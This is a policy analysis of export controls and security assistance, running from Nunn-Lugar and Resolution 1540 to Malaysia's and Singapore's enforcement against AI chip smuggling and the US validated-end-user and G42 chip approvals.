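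The Security Council's 1540 Committee collects reports from governments and matches requests for help with donors. It has no assistance budget of its own and cannot punish a state that does little. In 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to 2032. American and European advisers can use Resolution 1540 to present a new law as an existing UN obligation rather than a favour to Washington. They cannot make that argument for AI chips, because the resolution covers materials for weapons of mass destruction and no comparable UN rule obliges a country to control computing hardware.

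### Laws passed and shipments stopped

Parrish and Robinson credit American assistance with helping Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan set up the laws and offices that export controls need, but think it achieved less in Georgia and Belarus. They consider the work relatively inexpensive. The Commerce Department, for example, received $4.4 million for its part in the region in fiscal year 1999.

Enforcement was "sporadic". In 1995 gyroscopes from strategic missiles were shipped from Russia to Iraq, and no one was ever prosecuted. Ukrainian officials said they had detected violations of their rules but had prosecuted nobody. The United States sanctioned several Russian firms over alleged transfers of missile technology to Iran, but the Russian government did not take them to court. Parrish and Robinson mainly blame domestic politics, which seems fair. That explanation also implies that better-drafted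 laws and more seminars could not have fixed the problem.

The evidence from the borders is better. Russian experts estimated that customs officials had caught about five attempts to smuggle radioactive or nuclear material in 1995. In 1998 the customs service reported about 100. Smuggling is unlikely to have increased twentyfold in three years, so better detection probably explains most of the rise, and Russian officials credited their new equipment. The rise is good evidence that the detectors worked. But because the total included imports as well as exports, and industrial isotopes as well as nuclear material, it is a poor measure of how much harder it had become to smuggle uranium for a bomb.

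One Russian official estimated that equipping all the main border crossings would have taken at least ten years without American help. Such estimates are rare, though this one comes from someone whose service was receiving the equipment. The help also cost little, with the Energy Department's detector programme in Russia receiving less than $1 million a year.

Governments did stop some shipments. In March 1998 officials in Azerbaijan seized a consignment of maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in missiles and centrifuges, on its way to Iran. In May 1999 Russian authorities blocked the illegal export of 6.7 tonnes of zirconium to China. In 1995 Kazakhstan's atomic energy agency halted a sale of 180 tonnes of beryllium, but only after 26.5 tonnes had left. American training may have contributed to any of these cases, but most of the assistance was still new when Kazakhstan's agency acted.

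Equipment also sometimes went unused, as it did at Russian warhead stores. GAO found in 2002 that radiation monitors meant for Lithuania had sat in the basement of the US embassy there for about two years while officials disagreed about the power supply.

The White House budget office (OMB) nevertheless rated the export control programme "Effective", the same top grade it gave CTR. OMB's *Export Control Assistance* bases the grade on good management, multi-year plans for each country, 25 offices abroad, and the "graduation" of five countries by 2005. A country graduated when its control system met international standards and it no longer needed American help. This test is more demanding than counting laws, but it still measures whether a country has a sound system on paper rather than how well that system stops illegal exports. The assessment does not report how many shipments were stopped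 or smugglers convicted.

| What officials or reviewers counted | Result | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Export control laws | Russia, Georgia and Kazakhstan had them by 2000 | Whether anyone enforced them |
| Firms at Russian seminars | More than 400 by autumn 1999 | Whether they refused suspicious orders |
| Countries that graduated | Five by 2005 | Whether controls lasted without American help |
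| Smuggling attempts caught by Russian customs | About 5 in 1995, about 100 in 1998 | How many attempts succeeded |
| Prosecutions in Ukraine | None by 2000 | Whether the threat of punishment deterred anyone |

Comparing countries that received help with countries that didn't would run into the selection problem again, because a government that invites American advisers to draft its export law has probably already decided that it wants one. Ford, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for such programmes, says the United States can do a great deal for a country that lacks the capacity to control technology, but often much less for one that lacks the will. A programme that works mostly with willing governments will therefore look successful, even though the unwilling ones may be the greater danger.

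### Malaysia's law and its permit for AI chips

A trading country can become part of another state's weapons programme, as Malaysia did. In 2003 American and European authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A Malaysian engineering company had made the parts for the Khan network, and said it had not known what they were for. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on such exports at the time.

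Malaysia's parliament passed an export control law, the Strategic Trade Act, in April 2010, days before the prime minister went to Washington for a summit on nuclear security. Malaysia modelled its control list on the EU's, which saved its officials from writing hundreds of technical definitions. The law covers transit, transshipment and brokering as well as exports, and it has a catch-all clause.

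The list did not include the American category for advanced AI chips, because the United States had created that category on its own. In July 2025, under American pressure, Malaysia used the Act to require a permit for the export, transit or transshipment of high-performance AI chips of US origin. Exporters had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. Most strategic trade rules cover an item because of what it can do, wherever it was made. This rule was unusual because it would not apply to a Chinese chip with the same performance, so in effect Malaysia was helping to enforce American policy.

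The rule gave customs officers grounds to seize the 72 servers, worth 52.9 million ringgit, in June 2026. On 15 October, at the same airport, they intercepted another 30 worth about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million), which had been declared as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that customs linked this shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June.

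The two seizures stopped actual shipments, a result that few evaluations of export control assistance include, but the quantities were small. If each server held eight chips, a common design, the seizures totalled 816 chips, about 0.6 per cent of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. The syndicate's repeated attempts suggest either that it lost little when officers caught it or that enough of its other shipments got through.

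The permit also covers only chips that are leaving Malaysia or passing through, so a data centre that imports servers and keeps them doesn't need one. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia lacked proper records of who was buying the chips and had asked the United States for a list. He asked how Washington could expect enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia wants to track the shipments in a public registry.

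### The licence requirement of November 2026

By then the United States had imposed its licence requirement on Malaysia and four other countries. It announced the rule on 16 November, a month after the second seizure and while it was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that denies passing Nvidia chips to China.

Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, so it had a lot to lose. Bankers were worried even before the announcement. Teoh (2026) reported on 13 November in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled.

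Johari told operators to comply with the American rules, but said Malaysia had received no evidence of its data-centre tenants re-exporting chips illegally. If they had, he wanted names and shipping documents, because "we cannot simply accuse" (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). BIS can put a foreign company on its Entity List when it has reasonable cause to think the company is a security risk, whereas a Malaysian prosecutor has to prove an offence under Malaysian law.

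Malaysia's trade ministry and customs began checking whether chips imported by Megaspeed and a Malaysian affiliate had been re-exported, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). After Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to do any business with them, including hosting them or leasing them capacity. A deputy minister also announced a wider review of chip re-exports under Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

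The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its semiconductor trade with the United States, worth 233 billion ringgit (about $57 billion), but would not accept conditions that kept Chinese companies from investing in the country. On 6 December he called the American restrictions "quite worrying" but said the situation was under control, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He asked two ministers to assess the restrictions' effect.

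In Ford's terms, Malaysia seems willing to stop smuggling but unwilling to shut Chinese companies out. The United States could help fill in the missing records fairly easily, because the new rule will give BIS the names of many importers through licence applications and the monthly reports of exempt American companies. US law keeps licence applications confidential, but the Commerce Secretary can release information from them in the national interest. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) adds that the rule requires data centres and exporters to check whether customers have owners in China or other restricted places. Malaysian investigators could also use the results of those checks if someone shared them.

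### How Singapore responded

Singapore passed its strategic trade law in 2002, eight years before Malaysia. Its difficulty with chips is different, because most of the chips recorded as sold there never arrive. In 2025 Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's explanation that companies record the sale in Singapore and send most of the chips straight to their destination.

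Even when goods never enter Singapore and customs officers cannot inspect them, investigators there can look into whether a local company lied about who would receive them. In February 2025 Singapore's police and customs began investigating several firms over possible false declarations. Prosecutors have since charged four executives in a case involving Nvidia chips.

Police investigated several companies, including Megaspeed, and a former executive, Alice Huang. They found too little evidence of offences relating to Megaspeed, but concluded that Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information. They issued a stern warning, and the government barred Huang from returning to Singapore. In June 2025 the authorities also let BIS officials visit Megaspeed to check its goods and documents.

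Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will help with American checks and act against businesses that use Singapore to evade those controls. This lets Singapore cooperate without accepting that American law applies on its territory. It also leaves a gap, because a company could break an American rule without lying to anyone in Singapore or breaking local law.

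Singapore got the same licence requirement as Malaysia, despite having an older law and a record of letting American inspectors in. But it quickly got a meeting with the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler. On 17 November he and Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. Malaysia was still asking for clarification at the time.

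### What a partner gains by enforcing

Countries that adopt strategic trade controls lose money and business. Delays at a port drive away honest traders as well as smugglers, and investigating a large data-centre tenant may upset investors. Governments accept these losses partly in the hope of easier access to foreign technology. Such incentives matter more for AI chips than they did for nuclear goods. Malaysia, for example, has little reason of its own to care whether a Chinese company gets an Nvidia server, and China is its largest trading partner.

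Suppose a US licence requirement would cost Malaysia $1 billion a year in lost investment, and strict enforcement by Malaysia would cut the chance of Washington imposing it from 80 per cent to 30 per cent. Enforcement would then save Malaysia an expected $500 million a year, apart from any other benefit. If Washington would impose the requirement whatever Malaysia did, enforcement would not produce this saving.

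The seizures make this worse, because each one showed both that Malaysian officers were doing their job and that smugglers were using the airport. If the US government counts seizures as evidence that Malaysia is a risky destination, a country that never inspected shipments would appear safer, and a customs service may prefer to make fewer seizures, or at least to publicise fewer.

American officials could answer that the pressure worked. It led Malaysia to create its permit rule, and within about two weeks of the November announcement Malaysia had excluded the blacklisted firms, begun a review and asked for the names of importers. A training course would probably have achieved less than Malaysia did in those two weeks. The diversion risk may also have been too great to wait for Malaysian enforcement to improve, particularly if the suspicions about Megaspeed are correct.

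Pressure can produce a quick response but may not sustain it. Malaysia still has reasons to cooperate, because BIS decides on applications case by case and could impose further restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, but these are mostly threats. The United States would give Malaysia a stronger reason to keep enforcing if it said what would end the licence requirement. It could ask for records of importers, regular inspections and prosecutions where the evidence supports them, and lift the requirement once Malaysia had met those conditions for a year or two. Both governments could then check whether Malaysia had done enough, and a seizure would count in Malaysia's favour.

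## When the two tools reinforce each other and when they conflict

Malaysia's chip trade now faces both an American licence requirement and Malaysia's own customs controls. How much each control adds to the other depends largely on the buyer's alternatives. They add more when a smuggler has only one route and must get past every check along it than when a buyer can switch to another way of getting the technology.

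### Several routes to the same technology

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. A foreign weapons programme can get a specialised machine in four ways. It can buy one directly from the manufacturer, with a 0.3 chance of success, or through a company in a third country, also with a 0.3 chance. It can have one stolen from a poorly guarded plant (0.2), or hire an expert who knows how to build one (0.1). If it tries all four, and success on one route does not affect the others, it gets nothing only when every route fails:

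0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.353

The programme therefore has a 64.7 per cent chance of getting the machine. Suppose licensing cuts the chance of a direct purchase to 0.05. Suppose also that assistance trains customs officers, which cuts the chance of getting the machine through a third country to 0.1, and improves locks and alarms, which cuts the chance of theft to 0.05. Neither tool affects hired experts.

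| Tools in use | Chance of success if the buyer tries all four routes | Chance if the buyer tries only the easiest |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.7% | 30% |
| Licensing | 52.1% | 30% |
| Assistance | 46.1% | 30% |
| Both | 26.9% | 10% |

When the buyer tries all four routes, licensing alone lowers its chances of success by 12.6 percentage points and assistance alone by 18.6. Using both lowers them by 37.8 points, more than the 31.2-point sum of the separate effects. Blocking a direct purchase makes a difference only if the buyer would have failed on the other three routes. Without assistance, that happens about half the time (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504). With assistance, it happens more than three-quarters of the time (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.770), so the same licensing rule prevents more acquisitions. Economists call such tools complements because each is more effective when the other is in use.

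The effect is starker if the buyer takes the easiest route. With licensing alone, it goes through the third country, and with assistance alone, it buys directly. Its chance of success is 30 per cent in either case. Someone who evaluated either tool alone would correctly find that it had achieved nothing and might recommend abandoning it, even though the two together cut the buyer's chances by two-thirds.

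Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) describes a similar case in Iraq. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to uranium enrichment, which needs no reactor, and acquired the technology largely without other governments noticing. In 1983 the CIA still thought Iraq's chances of being able to make a bomb by the 1990s depended critically on a foreign supplier selling it a large reactor. By the Gulf War of 1990–91, Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon. Bombing a reactor is much more drastic than refusing a licence, but it had the same weakness because it closed only one route to a bomb.

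### Two checks on one route

Suppose a smuggler has a 30 per cent chance of deceiving an exporter and then a 50 per cent chance of getting the goods past foreign customs, or 15 per cent overall. Licensing rules that make exporters screen their customers properly cut the first chance to 5 per cent, and customs training cuts the second to 20 per cent.

Better screening alone lowers the overall chance to 2.5 per cent, customs training alone lowers it to 6 per cent, and the two together lower it to 1 per cent. Customs training therefore removes 9 percentage points if exporters are careless but only 1.5 if they are careful. The tools are substitutes in this case, because each reduces what the other can add. A donor with a limited budget should send its trainers to places that handle goods from careless exporters or from countries with weak licensing.

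This result can reverse if the smuggler keeps trying and needs to succeed only once. With 50 independent attempts, success is almost certain with neither tool, 72 per cent likely with screening alone, 95 per cent likely with customs training alone, and 39 per cent likely with both. Using both tools reduces the probability by about 60 points, compared with about 33 points for the sum of their separate reductions, so they are complements again.

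A weapons programme that needs one rare machine is in that position. A company that needs thousands of AI chips is not, because it depends on how many shipments arrive. Out of 1,000 attempts, 150 would get through with neither tool, 25 with screening alone, 60 with customs training alone and 10 with both. Customs training would therefore stop 90 shipments if exporters did not screen, but only 15 if they did. The independence assumption also matters, because a smuggler who has bribed the right customs officer may succeed every time, however many shipments honest officers would have caught.

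### When help needs a licence

A state that gives security equipment to a foreign site is also exporting it. Encryption software, for example, can protect the records of a uranium store, but it is on dual-use control lists. If each replacement part needs its own licence, an alarm may stay broken while officials review the application. Governments can avoid this by approving a whole project in advance, if the licensing office and the programme's managers agree on what the project includes.

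A government may have good reasons to give a recipient security assistance while restricting exports to it. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling computers without a licence to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons centre, and paid a fine of $8.5 million. The US Energy Department was helping to secure nuclear material at the same centre. The two policies were consistent because a better alarm protects plutonium, while a faster computer can help design a warhead. The distinction is harder to draw when the security equipment would itself make weapons more usable, as can happen when a country shares weapon locks with a rival.

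Licensing powers can also help get security work done. *Beyond Nunn-Lugar* (Sokolski and Riisager, 2002) includes a proposal for Russia to store used reactor fuel from East Asia and Europe for a fee. Most of this fuel had originally come from the United States, so Russia needed American permission to take it. A working group recommended giving permission if Russia provided a more accurate inventory of its nuclear material and stopped separating plutonium from used fuel. The business might have been worth as much as $15 billion over ten years, some of which could have paid for Nunn-Lugar projects.

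Years of aid had not produced such an inventory, and permission to enter a large market was a stronger incentive than more fences. But the storage business never developed, so nobody found out whether Russia would have accepted the terms. The plan would also have given Russia a financial interest in importing more nuclear waste, which many Russians opposed.

### Money that the recipient can use elsewhere

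Aid is fungible if it lets the recipient spend its own money on something else, as opponents of Nunn-Lugar feared in 1991. Suppose the United States pays $100 million to dismantle missiles, and Russia had planned to spend $40 million on the same work. The aid adds $60 million to dismantlement and frees $40 million of Russia's money. If Russia spends a quarter of the freed money on new weapons, its weapons budget rises by $10 million. The aid frees no money if Russia had not planned to spend any on dismantlement.

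The objection therefore became stronger as Russia grew richer. It is also stronger for some tasks than for others. A defence ministry has its own reasons to guard its warheads, but it may have little interest in destroying an old stock of nerve agent. Donors can reduce the problem by choosing work the host would neglect, though they have to guess what that is, and the host has a reason to understate what it would do alone.

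People and buildings can be fungible too. GAO raised this problem in its findings on grants to weapons institutes, since a grant for civilian research can help an institute keep its weapons staff. Sokolski and Riisager cite official reviews that suggested poor monitoring meant American help could, in some cases, have maintained Russia's ability to develop weapons. That is a reason for better monitoring, but it is weaker than evidence that the aid led any institute to do more weapons work.

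The same book points out that while supporters of Nunn-Lugar were seeking another $316 million, Russia signed a $300 million arms deal with Iran. The deal is better evidence that the United States was paying to stop thefts from Russian sites while the Russian government openly sold dangerous technology than it is that American money funded the sale, which earned Russia money and needed no subsidy. Guards and alarms cannot stop a transfer that the host government has approved, and export controls could do so only if the host were willing to apply them to its own state companies.

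### Protection that encourages risk-taking

People sometimes respond to better protection by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Stafford and colleagues' 2022 model of a race to develop AI. In the model, investment in safety can increase the overall danger, because developers respond by deploying less mature systems sooner. Races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

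The same thing could happen with exports. Suppose a government approves 100 shipments a year to a country where smugglers divert 10 per cent of them. It then helps that country improve its customs service, and the diversion rate falls to 5 per cent. Reassured, it approves 300 shipments a year. Diversions rise from 10 to 15, even though each shipment is less likely to be diverted. When the diversion rate halves, total diversions still rise if the number of shipments more than doubles.

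This may still be a reasonable choice, because honest customers now receive 285 shipments instead of 90. It becomes a mistake if officials look only at the diversion rate and assume that the danger has halved. Licensing is one way to prevent that, because the government can improve security in the recipient country and still limit exports to it. But Stafford and colleagues' result comes from a theoretical model, so it shows that safety work can backfire under certain assumptions, not how often governments or developers behave that way.

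### Conditions, refusals and waivers

Congress tried to deal with several of these conflicts from the beginning. The 1991 Nunn-Lugar law let the United States help a country only after the president had certified that it was "committed to" six things. The Congressional Research Service lists them. The recipient had to be committed to:

- investing substantially in destroying its own weapons
- avoiding military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs, and not replacing the weapons of mass destruction it destroyed
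- not reusing nuclear components from destroyed weapons in new ones
- helping the United States verify the destruction
- complying with arms control agreements
- respecting human rights, including those of minorities

The first three conditions address the worry that aid is fungible. A country that spends its own money on dismantlement and limits its purchases of new weapons is less likely to be using American aid to finance those weapons. But the law did not define "substantial" investment or excessive modernisation, which gave presidents room to weigh American concerns about Russia against the value of the projects.

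The Clinton administration certified Russia for several years despite doubts about whether it was obeying agreements on chemical and biological weapons, because President Yeltsin had promised to resolve them. In April 2002 the George W. Bush administration looked at the same information and refused to certify Russia. As a result, it could no longer sign new contracts for CTR work there, and many projects stalled.

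The administration wanted the work to continue, so it asked Congress for permission to waive the conditions it had just said Russia failed to meet. Congress gave the president that power for three years, then made it permanent in legislation for fiscal year 2006. The president still had to issue a new waiver each year that he could not certify Russia.

After blocking funding for the chemical weapons plant at Shchuch'ye for two years, Congress allowed it again for fiscal year 2002, but only if Russia met conditions specific to the plant, including providing accurate information about its stockpile and committing at least $25 million a year to destroying chemical weapons. The general waiver did not cover these conditions, and Congress provided separate one-year waivers for fiscal years 2003 to 2005.

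The Bush administration defended the combination of conditions and waivers as a way to hold Russia to a high standard without having to end the programme. Some members of Congress agreed. They considered CTR a high priority but thought the United States could not ignore what Russia did in other areas. A stricter group thought Russia's nuclear cooperation with Iran and its military modernisation mattered more than the aid, and wanted to limit the president's power to waive the conditions. Others thought that no dispute should interrupt the destruction of old weapons. This last group prevailed when the 2007–2008 Congress repealed the conditions.

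Withholding this kind of aid also hurt the donor. If the United States stopped paying to destroy nerve agent because Russia might be hiding some, more nerve agent would remain. Russian officials knew that Washington wanted the weapons destroyed, and repeated waivers would have confirmed that it was reluctant to stop paying. Denying an export licence was a more believable threat, because it would lose an American company a sale but would not leave Russian weapons intact.

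Conditions tied to a particular project probably work better than broad ones. Officials can check whether Russia has budgeted $25 million for chemical weapons destruction, and that money helps destroy the weapons. Russia's overall commitment to human rights is harder to judge, and suspending a fence project is unlikely to improve it. Human rights are no less important, but another part of foreign policy is better placed to pursue them.

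### Whether assistance spreads weapons

The most serious evidence against assistance comes from studies of whether countries that receive civilian nuclear aid become more likely to seek nuclear weapons or to succeed in building them.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) is a statistical analysis of more than 2,000 bilateral agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, to share civilian nuclear technology, materials or know-how. Countries that received this help were more likely to start nuclear weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. The finding covered help that many people consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance was "proliferation-proof", and supported the argument with short studies of India and Pakistan.

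The proposed mechanism is that trained staff and existing equipment make a weapons programme cheaper, so a government that would not have started one from nothing may do so when a neighbour becomes threatening.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow used data since 1972 on technical projects that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs in member countries. Countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, from mining uranium to handling used fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. This is worrying because the IAEA, which also inspects civilian nuclear sites, exists partly to prevent that. The finding suggests that a donor's good intentions and inspections may not be enough.

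Both findings could partly reflect selection. A government privately considering a bomb has a good reason to sign nuclear agreements and request fuel-cycle projects. Suppliers also choose their partners. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of Fuhrmann's later book *Atomic Assistance*, suppliers use nuclear aid to strengthen alliances, limit their adversaries' influence and get better access to oil. Strategically important countries may also have dangerous neighbours. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but cannot measure a leader's private intentions.

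Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to Fuhrmann in the same journal, in *Correspondence* (2010). Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) covers a narrower kind of help, which he calls sensitive assistance: bomb designs, and technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel. If most of the danger lies there, suppliers can control a few technologies tightly and the rest fairly loosely, but if Fuhrmann is right, even a training course carries some risk.

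#### The case that civilian programmes hold countries back

Miller studied a different question, whether countries that operate or build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Twenty-eight countries had such programmes between 1945 and 2009 without ever pursuing a bomb. Ten pursued one while they had an energy programme, but the energy programme came first in only five of them.

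Miller accepts that nuclear power programmes give a country skills and materials useful for building weapons, but argues that they also restrain it from doing so. Reactors, foreign suppliers and inspections make a secret weapons programme easier to detect and increase the damage sanctions would do. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A country that imports its fuel and then starts a weapons programme risks losing a large part of its electricity supply.

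Export controls make this restraint much stronger. In 1978 the United States began requiring countries that bought its nuclear exports to accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities, including those the United States had not supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same policy in 1992. The two tools reinforce each other here because a country that depends on foreign supplies has more to lose, and licensing lets suppliers threaten to withhold them. A country that had never received any help would have less reason to fear a cut-off.

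The statistical evidence is less decisive than the argument. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a power reactor operating or under construction had a 0.51 per cent chance per year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.20 per cent for other countries. The difference seems to favour the traditional view, but it is based on only 4 starts in 780 country-years for the first group and 11 in 5,418 for the second. One of the four was Iran, where work on the power station had stopped by the time the weapons programme began.

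Miller then tested nine statistical models, using three measures of an energy programme. None showed a statistically significant link between such a programme and pursuing weapons, and in seven the estimated risk was lower with a programme. One of the other two controlled for a country's wealth and industry and counted reactors under construction. In that model, an energy programme raised the odds of pursuing weapons by 40 per cent, while a strong industrial base multiplied them by about seven.

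Miller acknowledges that, with so few cases, the failure to find a significant effect does not show that there is none. The seven negative results do make a large increase in risk less likely. There is even less evidence on whether weapons programmes succeed. Among countries that pursued weapons, four of the nine with energy programmes acquired the bomb, as did three of the eight without them. North Korea is hard to classify, and counting it as having an energy programme changes the rates from 44 and 38 per cent to 50 and 29 per cent.

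Fuhrmann and Miller measure different things, so both findings may be right. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. They could have gained training and contacts without coming to depend on imported fuel. They would then be better able to build a weapon and have less to lose by trying.

Countries rarely start weapons programmes. At an annual risk of 0.2 per cent, a country has about a 4 per cent chance of starting one within twenty years. If assistance tripled the annual risk, that chance would rise to about 11 per cent. This would be a serious drawback of nuclear aid, but most recipients would still never start a weapons programme.

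### How far this applies to aid that only secures technology

Most physical security work lacks the main mechanism that Fuhrmann describes, because projects such as fencing a uranium store do not teach anyone to enrich uranium. Some cooperative projects even reduce the host's ability to make a weapon, for example by sending its highly enriched uranium abroad and converting its reactor to lower-enriched fuel.

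Russia, where the United States spent most of its money in the early years, does not fit these studies well either. They measure whether a country starts a weapons programme or builds its first bomb, but Russia had already inherited thousands of warheads. The danger there was that aid might help Russia maintain or improve its arsenal. This is a problem of fungibility, and Fuhrmann's results provide little evidence about it.

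These studies are more relevant to countries without nuclear weapons. Grants to scientists are the closest match, especially if they support young people who have never worked on weapons. Training in nuclear accounting also teaches people to measure plutonium and uranium precisely, which is useful in a weapons programme, though less so than enrichment skills. Any large project can strengthen a country's nuclear agency, and Miller quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that such agencies may favour a bomb for bureaucratic reasons. A security project could have that effect without transferring any weapons technology, but none of the studies tests this.

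Security work can also produce the restraint that Miller describes. It brings foreign engineers to sensitive sites, where they may notice unusual activity. This works only as far as the host allows. At Mayak, for example, the Americans could not confirm what Russia had stored.

For each project, a donor can ask how much closer the recipient would be to a weapon if it expelled the donor's staff and kept everything they had supplied. Locks, alarms and fences would usually bring it no closer, while a reactor or a team trained in enrichment could bring it several years closer. The same question applies to AI. Helping a country guard the AI chips it already has adds little to what it can do with them, but also supplying the chips gives it computing power that it could keep using if relations with the donor broke down.

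## Offering chips in return for security commitments

The United States supplies AI chips to some countries whose governments it only partly trusts, and it has tried to make these sales safer by attaching security conditions. The buyer agrees to guard its data centre, keep out hackers, screen its customers and report how the chips are used. In return, it needs fewer licences or gets them faster. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) calls this a strategy of leverage. The alternatives are to keep advanced AI within a small group of allies, or to spread American technology as widely as possible before Chinese companies can compete.

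### Vetting a data centre in advance

A validated end user is a foreign company that BIS has vetted, so exporters can ship to it without applying for a licence each time. BIS already ran such a programme for companies in China and India. In October 2024 it added a version for data centres in other countries where AI chip exports needed a licence, except those under an arms embargo. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) sets out the terms.

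An applicant normally had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers and disclose any dealings with organisations on US blacklists. It had to describe the physical security at each site, the rules on which employees could enter, and its plans for cybersecurity and handling incidents. It also had to explain how much computing power each use would need and how it would keep banned suppliers' equipment out of its systems. The company's government had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe. A committee that included the Departments of Defense, Energy and State then reviewed the application.

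Successful applicants received a letter listing what they could import and on what conditions. A company might have to bar anyone working for a blacklisted organisation or limit the computing power it provided to countries of concern. It had to let US officials review its sites and records. Twice a year it had to send BIS an inventory of its chips, the dates they arrived, a description of how it was using them and a list of customers. It could move chips between its own approved sites but not pass them to another company in the same country.

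The inventory works like nuclear material accounting but is simpler, because inspectors can count chips exactly. The customer list addresses a risk that uranium does not pose, since a chip can do work for an unauthorised user without leaving its approved site.

BIS rewrote the programme three and a half months later, leaving little time to attract applicants or check whether their reports were accurate.

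### Bigger quotas for companies that accepted more duties

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the validated end user programme in two. "Universal" validated end users had to be headquartered in the United States or a close ally, and could equip data centres in most of the world after a single approval. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the United States and those allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. "National" validated end users needed a separate approval for each country, but could be headquartered almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed states.

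Both kinds had to meet FedRAMP High, the security standard that US agencies apply to their most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud. They also had to follow rules on physical security, staff and suppliers.

Companies that accepted the security duties could have far more chips in return. In a country such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE), companies without validated status shared a national limit of 790 million TPP until the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A single national validated end user could install up to 5,064 million TPP there, or about 320,000 H100s, which is more than six times the limit shared by all the companies without that status.

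The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster says two parts survived, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US authority over chips made abroad with American technology. Neither part offers chips in return for security commitments. The 2024 programme came from a separate rule, so rescinding the Diffusion Rule did not necessarily end it. But the November rule also amended the part of the regulations that contains the programme, so its original terms may no longer apply.

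### Microsoft's contract with G42

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Its earlier business with Huawei and other Chinese companies worried American officials. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42. After consulting the US and UAE governments, the two companies signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", a contract to which neither government was a party.

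G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, protect the technology it received and check who its customers were. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. The US government had leverage over Microsoft because the company still needed licences to ship the chips.

Microsoft's engineers work with these systems every day and could well notice things a visiting official would miss. But Microsoft owned part of G42, so reporting a serious breach would have damaged its own investment. A government that relies on a company to police its business partner needs some way to check the company too.

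The United States was slow to issue the licences. Winter-Levy reports that Microsoft complained repeatedly about the delay, which continued even after G42 had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei technology. As in Malaysia, a partner had done much of what Washington asked and was still waiting for the benefit. According to Emirati sources, the Chinese government cited the delays as proof that the United States was an unreliable partner.

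Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had obtained licences for the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips under the Biden administration and another 60,400 in September 2025. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the combined amount equals about 26,000 H100s (81,900 × 4,992 TPP ÷ 15,830). Newsio's *U.S. greenlights AI chip exports to Gulf tech giants* (2025) points out that Microsoft's announcement did not mention G42, which received its own approval about two weeks later.

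### The Emirati and Saudi approvals

The United States and the UAE agreed in May 2025 to develop an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of power. The UAE promised to strengthen its rules against diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. American companies made deals with Saudi Arabia at about the same time. *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia’s Humain* describes a plan to ship 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government.

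The approvals followed in November, when the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The statement did not explain the requirements, and the people who discussed the approvals with Hawkins for *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* declined to give details.

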